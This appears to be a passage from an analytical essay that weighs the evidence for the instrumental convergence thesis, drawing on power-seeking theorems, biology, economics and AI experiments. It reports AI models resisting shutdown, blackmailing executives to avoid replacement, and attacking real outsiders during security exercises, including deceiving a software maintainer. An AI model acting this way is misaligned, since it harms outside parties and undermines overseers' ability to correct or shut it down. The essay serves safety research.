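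The third row shows that more options don't always make a choice more attractive. Suppose one path leads to outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries, both of which make X less likely and Y more likely. The second path offers more power by this measure, but the agent will take it only if it prefers Y to X. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference. The extra option helps only agents that would have taken the second path anyway.

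In most real choices, an agent gains some possibilities and loses others, so the first two comparisons rarely apply. The two that allow relabelling cover more choices but still leave many unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could settle the remaining cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine with a little over 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome except one should choose the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, over the second, where it has a 92% chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. We can't say which position a random agent would prefer unless we know which kind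 of agent is more common.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction unless an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which would let it bring about any outcome it liked. For every agent that maximises expected utility, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, so the gaps in the ranking matter much less in that case.

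### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also gives an agent random desires, but lets it care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is survival. Among three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

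A stronger bias appears when one choice leads to others. Suppose an agent can take a prize today or wait, and four more prizes will follow, one each day. If its desires for the five prizes are random and independent, there is only a 20% chance that today's is its favourite, so it will wait 80% of the time. Gallow finds that agents also tend to preserve their desires, for a similar reason. In the simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them is sure to get a third. One of the first two is the best of the three with a probability of 2/3. (Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

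Gallow doesn't think these biases amount to a desire for survival, resources or power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which leaves it no further choices, and Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. A bias towards having more choices later can therefore be a bias towards risking death.

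### Counting the derivations

Thorstad observes that most of the theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues, which suggests that we shouldn't count them separately. His 2026 paper lists three such follow-ups, but one, by a different Turner, is about merging with AI and isn't a theorem paper. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, gives the correct list. One of the two genuine follow-ups is Krakovna and Kramar (2023), which extends the approach to trained agents.

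The other theorem, from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, no longer requires that agents act optimally or observe everything. This is an improvement, because optimal behaviour was one of the least realistic assumptions. But a more general theorem replaces the original in the cases both cover. If the second theorem's assumptions hold whenever the first's do, someone who knows the second learns nothing more about the conclusion from the first.

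Tarsney's derivation is more separate, since it uses no Markov decision process and no sum of rewards. But Tarsney acknowledges close parallels between his definitions of power and instrumental convergence and those of Turner and colleagues, and both rely on relabelling to express what holds for most goals. Gallow's assumptions about random desires serve a similar purpose. The power of 2/3 in the right-hand room, the 80% chance of waiting for a better prize and the 2/3 chance of keeping one's desires all arise because the best of several random numbers tends to be higher than a single one.

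This agreement is valuable by the standard of Kuorikoski and colleagues, because it makes it very unlikely that the bias towards keeping options open comes from a simplifying assumption of one model, such as discounting or infinite time. But the three derivations count as only one piece of evidence on whether real agents' goals resemble random ones, and their agreement doesn't make that any more likely.

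The exception Thorstad mentions is *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. As Tarsney describes it, their agent divides resources among separate regions of the world, and how it uses them at one step determines how many it has at the next. Even if the agent doesn't care about a region, it generally has a reason to take resources from there to use elsewhere. This argument doesn't average over relabelled goals, so most of Thorstad's points about relabelling don't affect it. It needs other assumptions, chiefly that resources from one region are useful in another and that the agent gains more by taking them than it uses up in doing so.

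We can therefore fairly count two derivations, one from the value of keeping options open and one from the value of resources. Both still assume an agent that pursues its goals efficiently and does not object to the means. If an agent objected strongly enough to taking what belongs to others, neither derivation would give us a reason to expect it to do so.

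## Which claim about power each body of evidence supports

Power can be useful to an agent that never tries to get it. For this reason Thorstad divides the instrumental convergence thesis into claims of increasing strength:

1. **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
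3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains Goal Realization, a claim about what would serve an agent's goal, and presents Goal Pursuit, a claim about what the agent will do after weighing all its goals, as a consequence. Thorstad denies that Goal Pursuit follows. Thorstad has many goals that money would help with, but wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

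The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how far a system would go to achieve its goals. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. An AI system whose values differ slightly from ours, such as Thorstad's example of one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, needn't seek such control either. To go to catastrophic lengths, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some achievable goal so much that it outweighed the harm.

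Suppose a reader gives Goal Pursuit a probability of 50%, and thinks that if it is true, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has a 10% chance of being true as well. The catastrophic claim then has a probability of 5%. Now suppose a new finding multiplies the odds of Goal Pursuit by 9, but is equally likely whether agents would go to catastrophic lengths or stop well short of them. The probability of Goal Pursuit rises to 90%, but the probability of the catastrophic claim rises only to 9%. More findings of this kind could never raise it above 10%. Only evidence about how far agents will go could do that.

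However, the catastrophic claim is stronger than the argument for existential risk requires. In Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad presents it, the premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. A few such systems could make this true even if most agents never did so. We therefore need to know both how common a behaviour is among agents and how extreme it can be.

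The power-seeking theorems mainly support Goal Realization. They are relevant to Goal Pursuit only if real agents' goals resemble random ones. The other three bodies of evidence concern what organisms, people and machines actually do.

### Organisms that outgrow their food

In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, which had no wolves and plenty of lichen. According to David Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968), the herd grew to 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by the summer of 1963. By then the animals had badly depleted the lichen they needed in winter, and fewer than 50 survived the crash that followed.

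Selection explains this growth better than planning does. Reindeer eat and breed readily because they descend from animals that did so. An agent that wanted food as a means to a later goal would have had good reason to limit the herd while lichen remained.

Selection can also favour restraint. In a 2006 experiment, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew bacteria in many small wells, together with a virus that kills them. The viruses planned nothing, but they evolved to use up their hosts less aggressively when they could move only between neighbouring wells, while more aggressive viruses took over when they could spread more widely.

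This kind of growth is poor evidence for Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about intelligent agents. Reindeer and microbes would multiply just as they do now even if Goal Pursuit were false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The herd's lack of restraint is also no evidence for the catastrophic claim, because the agents in that claim, unlike reindeer, could foresee a shortage.

The evidence gives slightly more support to Goal Realization, since food and space help organisms with very different ways of life. But Goal Realization is about a wide range of final goals, and selection in every lineage favours whatever leaves descendants. We would still expect organisms to spread as they do if resources helped with reproduction and very little else.

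### Firms and states

Managers do plan, so their behaviour can be evidence for Goal Pursuit. Economists have long suspected that some managers expand their firms beyond what is good for the owners, because running a larger firm brings more pay, prestige and influence. Jarrad Harford's *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (1999) found that firms with unusually large cash reserves were more likely than others to try to buy other companies. Judging by share prices, their bids destroyed about seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash, and operating performance declined afterwards.

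This fits a desire for larger empires, but overconfidence could also explain it. In 1986 the economist Richard Roll suggested that bidders overpay because they trust their own valuations too much, and an overconfident manager with spare cash would also make bad acquisitions. As a rough guess, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, meaning Harford's findings would be 1.5 times as probable if most managers pursued power as they would be if few did.

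Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) found evidence against empire-building. It studied American states that had passed laws making hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers less reason to fear unhappy shareholders. If these managers had wanted bigger firms, they would probably have built more plants, but they built fewer. They also closed fewer old plants and paid their workers more, while productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that active empire-building may not be the norm and that managers may prefer a quiet life.

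A defender of Goal Pursuit could say that managers who keep old plants open are holding on to influence, which fits a definition of power-seeking that includes keeping power as well as gaining it. But if both expansion and stagnation count as power-seeking, neither study tests the claim. If Goal Pursuit predicts expansion, Bertrand and Mullainathan's results offset much of the support from Harford's.

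We mostly hear about the states that won. The historian Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, after larger states had absorbed most of the others. Even if only one ruler in ten had wanted to conquer anyone, a large share of the territory would have ended up under conquerors. Expansion would therefore be almost as common among famous states if Goal Pursuit were false.

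Kings and empires are better evidence for a claim about *some* agents, since a single conqueror shows that an intelligent agent may seek power even when doing so causes enormous harm to others. Conquerors are also the nearest human examples of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but they are rare, which is a reason to doubt that a wide range of agents would behave like them.

### AI systems up to 2023

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) drew on published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers, none of them sceptical about existential risk. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In a boat-racing game, for example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race.

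Hadshar thought the conceptual arguments for power-seeking were strong but found no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. In tests, language models had expressed a willingness to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Hadshar pointed out that the models might only have been imitating text from their training data, and that expressing willingness is different from acting.

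Hadshar also suggested that the systems of the time might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, the lack of examples was no evidence against Goal Pursuit, because we would have expected that lack whether or not the claim was true. That explanation is much weaker for agents that can work on one task for a day or more.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

In Palisade's shutdown experiments, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), models worked on a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model could prevent the shutdown by interfering with a script. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one.

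The fall from 79 to 7 suggests that many of these models were trying to complete their instructions. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind clearly told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models stopped interfering, which supports this explanation. But unclear instructions can't explain all the interference, because in Palisade's full study of thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

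A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving as the thesis would lead us to expect, even though it might not seem to be seeking power. Bostrom's agent, too, keeps running only so that it can calculate more digits of pi. The results therefore support Goal Pursuit, but weakly, because the shutdown was the next obstacle in the task. A model that had simply learned to get past obstacles would also have interfered, even if it would never have taken steps to protect itself in advance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* likewise cautions that choosing to keep running doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

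Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, came closer to separating the two. The researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies, where the models could read email and learned that they were about to be replaced. In the main version, a model could try to save itself by blackmailing an executive, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The researchers found that a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful behaviour even when the company's goals did not conflict with the model's. In a related scenario, where models could leak secrets, they almost never did so when there was neither a threat nor a conflict.

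This comparison makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to ordinary persistence, but the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The scenario also resembles many stories about threatened computers, and a model may have acted as the computers in those stories do.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Models were trained on short replies in which an assistant argued that shutting it down would waste unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. An AI auditor put the models through 36 scenarios of up to eight turns each, and a judge scored their self-preservation from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own survival, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. The control was weak because the replies meant to leave out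 reasons contained some arguments for continuity. Still, the study suggests that a model can learn from examples to defend its own existence, without working out that survival would help it achieve its goals.

Imitation, trained persistence and researchers' choice of scenarios could produce results like these even if Goal Pursuit were false. If the results have a 90% probability when Goal Pursuit is true and a 50% probability when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. They are weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a model that will blackmail one fictional executive may still be very unlikely to try to disempower humanity.

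### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

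The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered another incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to deceive the maintainer of an unrelated software project into accepting malicious code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

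Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full study of it. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

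They then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
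| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A low rate doesn't always mean that a model was unwilling. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it expected practical difficulties. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved well partly because they more often recognised that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

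Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. Its bad arguments all supported the claim that its target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They thought its underlying motivation was probably to complete assigned tasks, but said this was hard to analyse.

Both investigations therefore favour reckless pursuit of a task over a wish for power as the explanation. But the two can overlap. Mythos 5 looked for money and created accounts because it needed them for its task, so in a weak sense it was seeking power.

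But these were steps in the exercise itself, which was about gaining access to systems. A model with no general tendency to acquire resources, but willing to use any route to the answer, would have taken the same steps. The incidents are perhaps 80% or 90% as probable if Goal Pursuit is false as if it is true, so they add little support for it. An agent that collected access it did not need, or kept access for use after the exercise, would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it did not test for hoarding.

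The incidents are more useful for assessing Thorstad's argument about scruples. To show that language models understand that goals have limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues compared models' answers with their actions, and six of the seven models often continued an attack that they said, when asked directly, would harm real people. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models. Even so, a model's answer to a moral question is not enough to show what it will do during a long and difficult task.

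This weakens one reason for thinking that agents will pass up useful but harmful means, but it doesn't show that most agents lack scruples. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Nothing in either investigation suggests that a model wanted to disempower humanity, so the incidents would be almost as likely if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit were false.

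### A general claim about goal-directed systems

Defenders of the thesis can reply that all this evidence supports a more general claim, that systems good at reaching some outcome, whether through selection, training or deliberate planning, tend to gather whatever helps them reach it. In an interview for Hadshar's review, Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote one of the power-seeking theorems, called instrumental convergence a very clear argument and said we can observe some of its effects in human systems and corporations.

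Evidence about one kind of system can support a claim about another by making the general claim more likely. Suppose the general claim has a probability of 30%, and that Goal Pursuit, as applied to AI agents, is 80% likely if the general claim is true and 40% likely if it is false. The probability of Goal Pursuit is then 52%. A finding about organisms that tripled the odds of the general claim would raise the probability of Goal Pursuit to 62.5%. If selection explains the finding almost as well without the general claim, so that the finding multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the probability of Goal Pursuit rises to less than 54%.

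Critics can add that the general claim is ambiguous. It applies to reindeer if it means only that a system tends to use more resources, but not if it means that the system seeks resources *because* they will help with further goals. On the first reading, we learn little from it about an agent that can see reasons to stop. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, argues that showing that agents will seek power in any worrying sense requires substantive assumptions about what they are like and what motivates them. We can't get those assumptions about an AI system from evidence that reproduction favours growth.

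The defender's best answer is that training is a kind of selection. Developers reward models for completing tasks, much as natural selection favours organisms that reproduce. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, though they had little direct evidence of this. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and couldn't find a single cause. It found examples of this reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on. Even if training does select for finishing tasks by any means, it would produce general power-seeking only if it rewarded models for gaining more power than each task required.

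## Whether the four bodies of evidence add up

Several weak findings can make a strong case. If organisms, firms and states, theorems and AI agents each multiplied the odds of Goal Pursuit by only 1.5, all four together would multiply them by about 5, as long as we could multiply the separate ratios. The argument that we can needs six premises:

1. The four findings bear on one proposition, which uses "power" in the same sense throughout.
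2. Each finding is more probable if the proposition is true than if it is false.
3. The findings are independent given the proposition, and independent given each serious rival.
4. They have separate causes of error.
5. Nobody built or adjusted the proposition to fit them.
6. No single rival makes all four of them probable.
7. So the four together support the proposition by roughly the product of their likelihood ratios.

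The premises overlap, since a shared cause of error is one kind of rival explanation, but we can look for it separately by asking how the findings came about. We also need both premise 3 and premise 6, because a rival that predicts all four findings limits their joint support even if they are independent given that rival. Some failures are more serious than others. If the findings bear on different propositions, we shouldn't combine them at all, whereas an overlap in their errors only reduces their joint support.

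### Links between the four

Developers train language models on human writing, which describes ambitious people, growing firms and, in fiction, machines that resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of writing about AI by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI that each one saw. The models then had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on questions based on articles, and from 40% to 22% on questions based on textbooks. The remaining misaligned choices are hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. But the reduction shows that these models' behaviour depends partly on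 what people have written about AI.

Theory helped to decide which experiments researchers ran. Tice and colleagues made every misaligned option useful for a wide range of goals, citing Bostrom, and had a language model write the questions from texts on AI safety. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in six groups that follow the classic lists of convergent drives, such as evading shutdown and running copies of oneself. The theory suggested these tests without deciding their results, since the models could have chosen the other option every time. But such tests seldom cover behaviour that the theory doesn't mention, so we don't know how often models do strange things in general. Models also learn about the theory directly, because their training texts include essays on instrumental convergence.

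The theorems, economics and evolutionary biology share models of optimization. Economists describe firms as maximising profit, and biologists often describe organisms as if they were maximising their number of descendants. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition would leave mostly firms that behave like profit maximisers, whatever their managers intended. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price took game theory from economics to explain why animals seldom fight to the death. The agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. One defence is that optimization will eliminate agents who choose in any other way, because they are open to sure losses, but Tarsney doubts this. If the defence fails, all three may describe their subjects as more single-minded than they are. The reindeer counts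 from St Matthew Island would still be the same, but we would interpret them differently.

Cases in which something gained power are also easier to notice. Conquering states leave ruins and archives, and a herd that strips an island attracts more attention than one that stays the same size. With AI, some of the selection is deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". In a later study on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers describe finding concerning behaviour by exploring many simulated settings where failures would do harm. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it weakens the evidence that each discovery provides. Suppose a model behaves alarmingly in 30% of scenarios if Goal Pursuit is true and in 10% if it is false. Alarming behaviour in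 a single scenario chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If researchers try 20 unrelated scenarios and we hear only that at least one produced alarming behaviour, the ratio is about 1.1, because there was an 88% chance of this even if Goal Pursuit is false.

### When several AI models agree

Models from different companies are not fully independent sources of evidence, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

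With the formula for the effective number of sources, we can turn such correlations into a count. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The correct answer here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may be the people's mistakes.)

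Other measurements also show that models tend to make the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 model configurations checking product data for online shops were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families helps but leaves the errors far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

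Some of the figures exaggerate the dependence. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation appears to count agreement on correct answers as dependence too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. If half the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who picked probabilities completely at random would have a correlation of 0.75.

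Some results also suggest real independence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, compared with an average of 0.90 among eight weaker models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured the similarity of two models by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. After a correction for chance, shared failure was about half as strong among the least similar pairs as among the most similar, though still above chance.

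None of these studies measured whether results from different models mislead us in the same way about shutdown or blackmail. If whatever misleads us in a shutdown test were correlated between models at 0.34, as errors were between families in *SynthAVE*, the thirteen models in Palisade's study would count as about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise that number above 3.

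Defenders can answer that the models cannot be mere copies of each other because they behave so differently. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which ten models took a suspect shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. This variation makes the models look more independent, but it also makes them weaker evidence for a claim about a wide range of agents.

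### A calculation with four sources

The numbers in this calculation are illustrations, not estimates. Each of the four bodies of evidence has a 50% chance of tracking the truth about Goal Pursuit. Otherwise it is systematically biased, with equal chances of always indicating yes and always indicating no. For any one body:

- P(yes | true) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- P(yes | false) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

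A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3. All four bodies of evidence indicate yes, and the prior probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

As in the first example with these figures, the probability rises to 90% if the four bodies of evidence are entirely separate, but only to 25% if they all repeat the same information. They repeat the same information if they share one error, meaning that either all four track the truth or all four have the same bias. If they instead form two pairs, with an error shared within each pair, each pair counts as one body of evidence, so the ratio is 3² = 9 and the probability is 50%.

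We would rarely know which of these cases we were in. With a 20% chance that all four share one error, and an 80% chance that they share none:

- P(four yeses | true) = 0.8 × 0.75⁴ + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.253 + 0.150 = 0.403
- P(four yeses | false) = 0.8 × 0.25⁴ + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.003 + 0.050 = 0.053

The ratio is 0.403/0.053, or about 7.6, which makes the odds 0.84 to 1. If the chance of a common error is 5%, the ratio is 0.338/0.0162, or about 20.9.

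| How the four bodies are related | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Goal Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 81 | 90% |
| 5% chance of one common error | 20.9 | 70% |
| Two pairs, each sharing its error | 9 | 50% |
| 20% chance of one common error | 7.6 | 46% |
| One common error | 3 | 25% |

A small chance of a common error removes most of the gain because it makes false agreement much more likely. If Goal Pursuit is false, four separate sources will all wrongly support it one time in 256, but four sources with a common error will do so one time in four. The second probability is 64 times the first, so a common error can account for most of the probability of false agreement even when the error itself is unlikely. It accounts for 94% if its chance is 20%, and 77% if its chance is 5%. A chance of only 1.7% is enough to halve the ratio of 81.

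Agreement is itself evidence of a common error. Four yeses raise the probability of one from 20% to 68%, so the 90% and the 25% should be weighted by 32% and 68%, which gives a 46% probability of Goal Pursuit. Weighting them by the original chances of 80% and 20% would wrongly give 77%. In this example, the fourth yes slightly lowers the probability of Goal Pursuit, from 46.4% to 45.7%.

### The premises applied to the evidence

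Whether the findings bear on the same proposition depends on how broadly we define "power". Tarsney treats survival, resources, information and better cognition as ways of gaining power. In that sense, a spreading herd, an expanding firm and a model that avoids shutdown could all be examples of one tendency. But power in the theorems' sense need not include power over other people, which a king has. A theorem about options and a history of conquest therefore support the same proposition only if that proposition is very general, and such a general proposition implies little about whether people would lose control of anything.

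The best evidence for premise 2 comes from *Instrumental Choices*, because it tested whether usefulness affects what models do. Ten models worked on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs where it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 where it was useless. When the rules forbade it, they took it in 4 of 210 runs where the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 where that procedure could not finish the job. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. We would expect this pattern if agents pursue things because they are useful. But a shortcut that helps with one task is much less general than something that helps with almost any goal.

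Evidence from training is less favourable. Alparslan and colleagues tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its later training. They expected instrumental behaviour to appear during reinforcement learning, when the model is rewarded for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The share of answers showing such behaviour rose from 25% after the first stage to 46% early in reinforcement learning, but then fell to 12%. The model is small, and two AI judges agreed about only 55% of the answers at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, so if the model learned to reason at greater length, some later answers may have stopped before it reached a decision. The result doesn't refute Goal Pursuit, but it doesn't show the steady rise that would have supported it.

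Premise 3 seems plausible if we consider only the subject matter, since whether reindeer run out of lichen doesn't affect whether a proof is valid or a model blackmails an executive. It is less plausible if Goal Pursuit is false, because the AI evidence partly repeats the evidence from firms and states if models imitate people. Spiro found that models resemble people in forecasting too. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters' average errors across five subjects correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors, though five subjects are too few to establish much. It is easier to defend the independence of the evidence from organisms and theorems, since neither depends on learning from human writing.

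Most specific errors would affect only one body of evidence. A survey might miscount animals, a historian might rely on the winners' records, a theorem might rest on the assumption that real goals resemble random ones, and a prompt might be unclear. But the tendency to notice expansion more than restraint could affect everything except the validity of the proofs, including which theorems people try to prove. To keep even half of the ratio of 81, we would have to be more than 98% sure that no common error affects all four, which would be hard to justify given the links between them.

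On premise 5, the dates support the defender. Omohundro wrote in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, long before anyone could run a shutdown test on a language-model agent, so neither could have fitted the thesis to the results. Tarsney also proved that power often fails to rank an agent's options, which suggests that the definitions were not simply adjusted to give the answer that supporters of the thesis wanted. But everyone who proposed the thesis already knew that animals multiply and kings conquer. Known facts can support a hypothesis, as precession supported Newton's, but only if the hypothesis leaves little room for adjustment, and the phrase "many intelligent agents" leaves a lot. The AI evidence has the further problem that the hypothesis may have helped to produce it, because models had been trained on text about power-seeking AI before anyone tested them.

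### Rivals to instrumental convergence

Several explanations compete with the thesis over some of the findings:

| Rival | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for growth | Spreading organisms, surviving firms and states | AI agents, unless training also selects for growth |
| Imitation of human writing | AI agents that protect themselves | Organisms, and human ambition itself |
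| Trained persistence | AI agents that get past obstacles to a task | Self-protection that helps with no task |
| Role-play or unclear instructions | Some shutdown and blackmail results | Organisms, firms and states |
| Selective attention | Famous conquests, striking AI results | Differences between conditions in a planned experiment |

Imitation has the most direct support among the explanations of AI behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude models had resorted to blackmail. It concluded that the main cause was the model's original training on text, which later safety training had failed to override, rather than later training that accidentally rewarded blackmail. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved more often when the prompt gave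 the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

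The stories did not make blackmail any less useful for avoiding replacement. If the models had been working out what would serve their goals, and nothing else had changed, the stories should have made no difference. A defender of Goal Pursuit can reply that the stories may have given the models scruples that outweighed the advantage of blackmail. That would support Thorstad's view that what an agent does depends on all its values, but it would also fit the idea that an agent without scruples seeks power.

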